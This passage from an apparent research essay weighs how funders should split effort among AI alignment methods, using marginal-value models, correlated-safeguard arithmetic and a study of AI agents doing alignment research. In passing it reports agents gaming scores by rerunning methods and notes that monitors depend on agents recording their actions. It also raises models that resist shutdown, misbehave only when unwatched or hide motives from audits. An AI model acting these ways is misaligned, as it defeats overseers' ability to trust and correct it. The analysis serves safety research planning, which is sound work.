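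The second half has become harder to defend. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, where Cammarata works. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* also reports that Anthropic had already invested in Goodfire. OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a partnership as well as an acquisition, and Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

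The talks had not led to a completed deal, and a price of more than $5 billion would also pay for staff, technology and expected growth. Even so, a leading laboratory would be unlikely to consider paying that much for research it thought had no practical use. Its interest also followed serious incidents, which gave it both commercial and safety reasons to find out what had gone wrong.

Interpretability can also improve a product directly. Preference training sometimes teaches a model unwanted habits along with the intended ones. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models, described how Goodfire had used Ai2's training data and software to predict such changes. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the wider gains in ability. Any company that trains models would want this service, whatever it thinks about catastrophic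 risk.

Another reason companies may fund interpretability is to attract researchers who admire it. Amodei writes that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

The argument from commercial incentives also overstates companies' interest in the other methods. Companies will pay for reliable AI judges of code, but they have little immediate reason to adopt MONA or to study debate on questions with no answer key. Commercial interest therefore varies as much within each method as it does between methods. A funder can learn more by asking whether a company would pay for a particular project than by asking which method it uses.

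### Whether interpretability is overcrowded

Critics have long suspected that researchers choose interpretability because they enjoy it. It offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, and academics can follow it without first accepting a theory of AI takeover. It also teaches skills that lead to well-paid jobs in machine learning. Critics compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because the easiest problems to work on may not be the ones that most need solving.

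The figures give this some support. Reverse engineering has the largest estimate of any interpretability agenda in the table. Segerie's count of ARENA projects also supports it, but covers one group of trainees from more than three years ago. Ambitious interpretability may also have lost some of its most experienced researchers since Arb Research made its estimates, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from reverse engineering.

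Interpretability funding seems to follow recent results closely. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's account of the field, describes "tens of millions of dollars" arriving after researchers learned to separate mixed concepts in 2023. By 2024 and 2025 the methods had disappointed on real language models and the mood was gloomy, but the field has since begun to seem exciting again. Its reputation is therefore probably a year or two out of date as a guide to how crowded it is.

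Popularity also affects researchers and funders differently. If ten good candidates apply for one interpretability post, the one who gets it adds only the difference between their work and the runner-up's, and might do more good in a field that struggles to recruit. A funder who pays for another post, however, can quickly fill it with someone capable. Crowding should worry the funder only if existing researchers have already taken the best projects.

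Quick feedback makes research more enjoyable, but it also lets researchers discover that an idea has failed and move on, as the Google DeepMind team did with sparse autoencoders. The streetlight objection is much stronger against projects whose quick results have no relevance to larger models or to any safety problem.

### Neglected problems within popular methods

A method can have hundreds of researchers while almost none of them work on some of its most important problems. The table compares problems that attract companies or academics with problems that offer them much less reward. It is only a rough guide, because it is based on published work and likely incentives rather than headcounts.

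| Method | Problems that attract effort | Problems likely to receive less |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Mechanisms in small models, and tracing faults to training data | Whether tools still work on models that reason without words |
| Process-based training | Scoring the steps of mathematical solutions | Approval without regard to results, on long projects |
| AI-assisted feedback | Judging code and mathematics | Judging questions that have no answer key |
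| Adversarial training | Resisting jailbreaks | Misbehaviour that appears only when a model believes nobody is testing it |

Companies lose money when customers see a jailbreak or a wrong calculation, so they already have a reason to work on those problems. The problems in the last column mostly concern failures that a customer would not notice, or models that don't exist yet. Academics may also avoid these problems because the experiments take longer and a failed result is hard to publish.

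One extra person adds at most 0.2 percent to the workforce in iterative alignment and 5 to 50 percent to that in weak-to-strong generalization. Someone who joins a company's training team to study misbehaviour that its tests miss would be counted in the most crowded agenda, but could still be one of very few people working on that problem.

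## How to divide effort when nobody knows which method will work

Headcounts show where researchers are, but a funder also has to guess which methods can succeed and how much success would be worth. A simple model combines the three:

marginal value = p × V × g

Here p is the probability that a method can work at all, V is the safety benefit if it does, and g is the share of that benefit that one more researcher adds. V should count only benefits that the other methods don't already provide, since methods can replace or strengthen one another. Nobody has measured p or V for any of the four methods, so the examples here use invented values for them. The model is mainly useful for finding out which guesses a decision depends on.

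### How much one more researcher adds

Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* estimates g for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. It assumes that researchers solve a problem once their total effort reaches some unknown threshold between x and y researcher-years. Someone who knows very little might think the threshold as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 100 and 1,000. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then:

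ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success, which economists call logarithmic returns. After z researcher-years of effort, one more adds about 1/(z × ln(y/x)) to the chance of success, so its value is inversely proportional to the effort already made.

This assumes the problem has a solution. When one reader asked how long a person should expect to practise a Harry Potter spell before it worked, the reply was to multiply the result by the probability that the task is possible, which is p in the formula above.

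Unsuccessful work should lower p. Suppose a method starts with p at 50 percent and a threshold somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. After 100 unsuccessful researcher-years p falls to 43 percent, and after 1,000 it falls to 33 percent. The next researcher-year has a 0.062 percent chance of success in the younger field, with 100 years of work behind it, and a 0.0072 percent chance in the older one, with 1,000. The chance is about nine times higher in the younger field, close to the factor of ten that the simple rule gives.

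Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that a research field tends to progress steadily when effort grows exponentially, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. For instance, the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. He expected this pattern to fail in very young fields, where returns may be higher, and in very old ones, where they may be lower.

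It also fails when one method is slow but certain to work. If Cammarata is right that most neurons can be interpreted one at a time, labelling them all may be predictable work, with the last thousand neurons taking about as much effort as the first thousand.

### An example with two methods

The rule depends on all the effort made so far, but the current number of researchers, n, is a fair substitute when two fields have grown at similar rates. The formula becomes:

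marginal value = p × V × c/n

The constant c sets how quickly a field makes progress. If it is the same for both methods, it doesn't affect which is better.

Suppose 200 people work on interpretability, which has a 30 percent chance of working and would then be worth 100 units. Suppose another 20 work on process-based training in MONA's strict sense, which has a 10 percent chance of working and would then be worth 50. The next researcher adds c × 0.3 × 100/200 = 0.15c units in interpretability and c × 0.1 × 50/20 = 0.25c in process-based training. They add more in process-based training because interpretability has six times the expected value but already has ten times as many people.

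The next researcher is equally useful in either method when the ratio of the two methods' staff matches the ratio of their p × V, which here is six to one. Process-based training reaches that point at about 33 people, so a funder with 20 new posts should put about 14 into process-based training and 6 into interpretability. Under logarithmic returns, the best division of a whole workforce is in proportion to each method's p × V, so even a method with a small chance of success should get some of the effort.

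Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the ranking is.

| Changed assumption | Interpretability | Process-based training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | **0.25** |
| 40 people already work on process-based training | **0.15** | 0.125 |
| Process-based training has a 5% chance of working | **0.15** | 0.125 |
| Interpretability has a 60% chance of working | **0.30** | 0.25 |
| Only 100 interpretability researchers work on relevant problems | **0.30** | 0.25 |
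| Other methods already provide half of interpretability's benefit | 0.075 | **0.25** |

The assumption about returns matters as much as any of these. Cotton-Barratt cites a study in which the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of a field's size in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If both methods follow the square-root rule, the value of another researcher falls as 1/√n. Interpretability then scores 30/√200, or about 2.1, against 5/√20, or about 1.1, so the ranking reverses even though no other number has changed. Both fields are young, so the square-root rule may well apply to them.

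### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours compares global problems in much the same way. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good an extra person does is the product of three terms:

- **Scale:** the good done by solving the whole problem.
- **Solvability:** the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort should solve.
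- **Neglectedness:** how large an increase in effort one more person represents.

These match V, p × c (up to a constant) and 1/n. The framework is better known as importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours scores each term on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, then adds the scores. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the totals differ by four points or more, which is a factor of 100. In the example above, process-based training leads by a factor of 1.7, or less than half a point, which by that standard is too little to rank one method above the other.

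80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. The example has this flaw because it compares everything called interpretability with one kind of process-based training. A funder could instead consider a narrower question within interpretability, such as whether tools work on models that reason without words, which very few researchers may be studying. The funder would then have to keep the same definition throughout, because counting only those few researchers while crediting them with the benefit of the whole field would be inconsistent.

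### Checks that fail together

The formula values each method separately, but a developer will probably use several at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the combined risk then depends heavily on whether the methods fail in the same cases. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in 10 percent of cases if they always fail together.

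Real safeguards lie somewhere in between. Let s be the chance of a condition that defeats every safeguard at once, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities, and let q be the chance that each one fails otherwise. With k safeguards:

P(all fail) = s + (1 − s) × q^k

If s is 2 percent and q is 10 percent, one safeguard leaves a risk of 11.8 percent and three leave 2.1 percent. A fourth of the same kind would remove less than 0.1 percentage points. A different safeguard that misses half of all dangerous models, but isn't affected by the shared condition, would remove about one percentage point, more than ten times as much.

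Dung and Mai, like Nanda, therefore favour techniques that are less likely to fail when the others do, often even over more reliable ones. They examined seven techniques and seven general ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. Their analysis was theoretical because nobody can yet observe how these techniques fail on much more capable systems.

AI judges may be a case of this, because their mistakes tend to be alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found substantially more overlap between the errors of models with the same base design, but Goel and colleagues found signs that even switching to a different network architecture may not make errors much more varied. Adding more AI judges may therefore be like adding the fourth safeguard. Interpretability can also fail under the same conditions as other methods. For example, a company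 that skips safety work because a rival is catching up may skip the probes as well as the debates.

Dung and Mai also see value in keeping methods in reserve. If today's training started producing models that resist shutdown, developers would benefit from another way to train them. This strengthens the case for process-based training, which laboratories have little reason to adopt now because it may reduce performance.

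### What a small trial can teach

A method can be worth trying even if its average benefit is low. Suppose a funder can pay for 20 researcher-years, and an established method brings 1 unit of benefit per year. A new method has a 10 percent chance of bringing 5 units per year and otherwise brings nothing, for an average of 0.5. Spending everything on the established method gives 20 units.

If a two-year trial would show for certain whether the new method works, the funder could then put the remaining 18 years wherever they would do most good:

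0.1 × 18 × 5 + 0.9 × 18 × 1 = 25.2 units

The trial adds more than 5 units to the expected total even though it will probably fail. But if it gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, the expected total drops to about 20.5 units, hardly better than with no trial. A trial whose result would not change the funder's plans has no value of this kind.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has described how relying on a weak test slowed its work. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and tracked how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. These scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make the tools useful. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether the tools could make any activation readable, and later called its approach a significant tactical error. It learned far more from practical tasks such as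 the test on harmful requests.

A more informative trial would be to audit two versions of one small model, only one of which reasons in words, because the result could change how much a funder spends on today's interpretability tools.

### The time left

A method helps only if it is ready before the systems that need it. Suppose a project on probes would take two years and be worth 10 units if finished in time, while a study of how models form goals would take eight years and be worth 30. If a funder thinks there is an 80 percent chance that very capable systems are more than two years away and a 25 percent chance that they are more than eight, the projects have expected values of 8 and 7.5 units. If the chance of more than eight years is 50 percent instead, the longer project has an expected value of 15 units and is clearly better.

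The date when developers need a result also matters because, in the logarithmic model, the value of an extra year of work depends on the total effort made by then, not on the total today. Suppose total effort on interpretability doubles before that date, while effort on process-based training grows fivefold because companies find that they need it. The values in the earlier example become 0.15/2 = 0.075 and 0.25/5 = 0.05, so interpretability is the better choice, although a funder who looked only at present headcounts would choose process-based training.

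Cotton-Barratt made a related point about research that somebody will do eventually. Doing it now is valuable because the results arrive sooner, so a funder shouldn't claim credit for everything that follows. But if very capable systems arrive soon, a delay of a few years may make the results too late to help, and doing the work now could have nearly its full value. This favours projects that no company is likely to take up in time.

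### A researcher's own skills

80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. The gap between the two methods in the example is much smaller. A researcher who would be twice as productive in interpretability as in process-based training would add 0.30 units in interpretability instead of 0.15. That is more than the 0.25 they would add in process-based training, so they should choose interpretability.

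However, the range of 10 to 100 compares different people, while a career choice depends on how well the same person would do in two fields. That difference is probably smaller, because someone who is good at designing experiments on language models can use that skill for debate, probes or adversarial training. It may be larger for someone with unusual knowledge, such as a psychologist who has spent years studying how people judge arguments and could improve debates for human judges.

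80,000 Hours adds that people underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they can become about a new subject, and tend to continue with what they already do. A graduate who has spent a year on sparse autoencoders therefore has reason to question whether interpretability suits them best. Spending a few weeks on a project in another field would give them a fairer comparison.

For a funder, fit is mostly a reason to judge applicants as well as methods. If the best process-based proposal comes from an average team and the best interpretability proposal from an excellent one, the difference between the teams can easily matter more than how the methods rank in the model.

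### Easy, intermediate and hard scenarios

So far V has been a single number, but a method's value depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic chose research on this basis. In optimistic scenarios, techniques such as Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but a substantial effort can prevent it. Anthropic thought that improving existing techniques would achieve a lot at the easier end of this intermediate range, and that interpretability was the most promising approach at the harder end. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the most useful research provides convincing evidence of this.

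The table gives invented probabilities for these scenarios and invented values for one more researcher in each.

| Scenario | Probability | Interpretability | AI-assisted feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| Medium-easy | 30% | 1 | 4 |
| Medium-hard | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Pessimistic | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Average value | | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Interpretability and AI-assisted feedback tie. Moving ten percentage points of probability from medium-easy to medium-hard raises the figure for interpretability to 2.1 and lowers that for AI-assisted feedback to 1.4. Two funders who agree about what each method does can therefore disagree about where to put the next researcher if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

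A funder who knew which scenario was real could always choose the better method, which would raise the average value of a researcher from 1.7 to 2.9. Anthropic made gathering this information one of its top priorities. But the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If training produced models that passed even very hard tests, Anthropic thought it would be nearly impossible to tell optimistic and pessimistic scenarios apart using other approaches, and "merely very difficult" using interpretability. This is a stronger argument for interpretability than its average in the table, but it depends on tools that can detect a well-hidden motive, and audits of planted behaviour have so far given little evidence of such tools.

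Anthropic spread its effort across interpretability, scaling up supervision and process-based learning because it thought a wide range of scenarios was plausible. It thought scaling up supervision might be the most promising way to train safe systems beyond human ability, and process-based learning might be the most promising path up to human level and somewhat beyond.

### When AI agents do the research

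AI agents have begun to do some alignment research, so the effort spent on a problem could change much faster than it does through hiring. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and reward hacking (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

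Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model on one graphics processor for about half an hour. The agent then saw the model's scores and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor had to approve their code.

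For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the methods that the team put through further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On deception, they closed an average of 85 percent, compared with 20 percent for methods from six experienced safety researchers.

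The comparison with human researchers favors the agents, because the 28 researchers in the study had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, excluding the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours at $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

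The methods may also have caused losses of ability that the study could hardly detect. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods passed the check for lost ability because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they could measure success. They contrast these failures with problems such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, where people could miss an agent's errors because their own judgement is flawed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) had already tried agents on that problem, but the August results don't show that agents can be trusted with research whose success is hard to check.

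In the logarithmic model, cheap agents reduce the value of adding another human researcher to a measurable problem. If 20 people work on the problem and agents add the equivalent of 180 more, the next person adds a tenth of what they would have added without the agents. Agents can't work on a problem if nobody can score the results, so the value of another person there stays the same. People should therefore move towards problems without good measures, such as misbehaviour that appears only when an AI believes nobody is watching.

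Building a good measure may be better still. Someone who joins the 20 people adds about c/20, or 0.05c. Someone whose new benchmark lets the agents join, raising the total from 20 to 200, adds c × ln 10, or about 2.3c, 46 times as much. Even with a 10 percent chance of success, trying to build the benchmark would be more than four times as valuable as joining. But a misleading benchmark would lead the agents to improve the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues found that training against only one benchmark did not lead to gains elsewhere, so a useful measure probably has to include several different tests.

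This does not favour any one of the four methods as a whole. Agents can try many ways of training against known jailbreaks, many probes on labelled examples, or many auditing tools on models with planted behaviours. In the work on flattery, they produced cleaner training examples with activation steering, a tool that came from research on models' internals. Deciding whether an explanation of a model's natural behaviour is correct remains much harder to automate.

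An early test suggests that agents may soon help train leading models. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The team did not test whether such gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the audit may miss the failures that matter most.

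Agents also need supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and none of the reported methods came from cheating. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Anthropic warned that future models might not do this. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could fall behind capability research if the remaining failures appear only after days of work, because agents would then get feedback much more slowly.

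### Whether the numbers hide guesses

A calculation to two decimal places can make a guess look like a finding. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that different assumptions can greatly change such estimates, and that an incomplete model can mislead people who would have done better with common sense. This criticism applies strongly to the example with two methods, because p, V and n are each uncertain for both. If each of the six numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are unrelated, the ratio between the methods could easily be wrong by a factor of about 15, which is much larger than the calculated advantage of 1.7.

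The usual reply is that people who refuse to write down numbers are still guessing. When interpretability has 200 researchers and process-based training has 20, a funder who gives the next hundred posts to interpretability is acting as if it were at least 15 times as promising, assuming logarithmic returns. Stating that number lets other people ask for the reasons behind it. 80,000 Hours makes a similar defence, and adds that explicit estimates can reveal large differences that intuition would miss. It also weighs its scores against other evidence.

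The reply works best when the differences are large. The differences between whole methods are probably too small to settle the choice using the model, and a funder who treated a lead of 1.7 as decisive would be making the mistake the critics describe. Particular projects can differ much more, for example building a benchmark compared with becoming the twenty-first researcher on a problem that agents can already work on.
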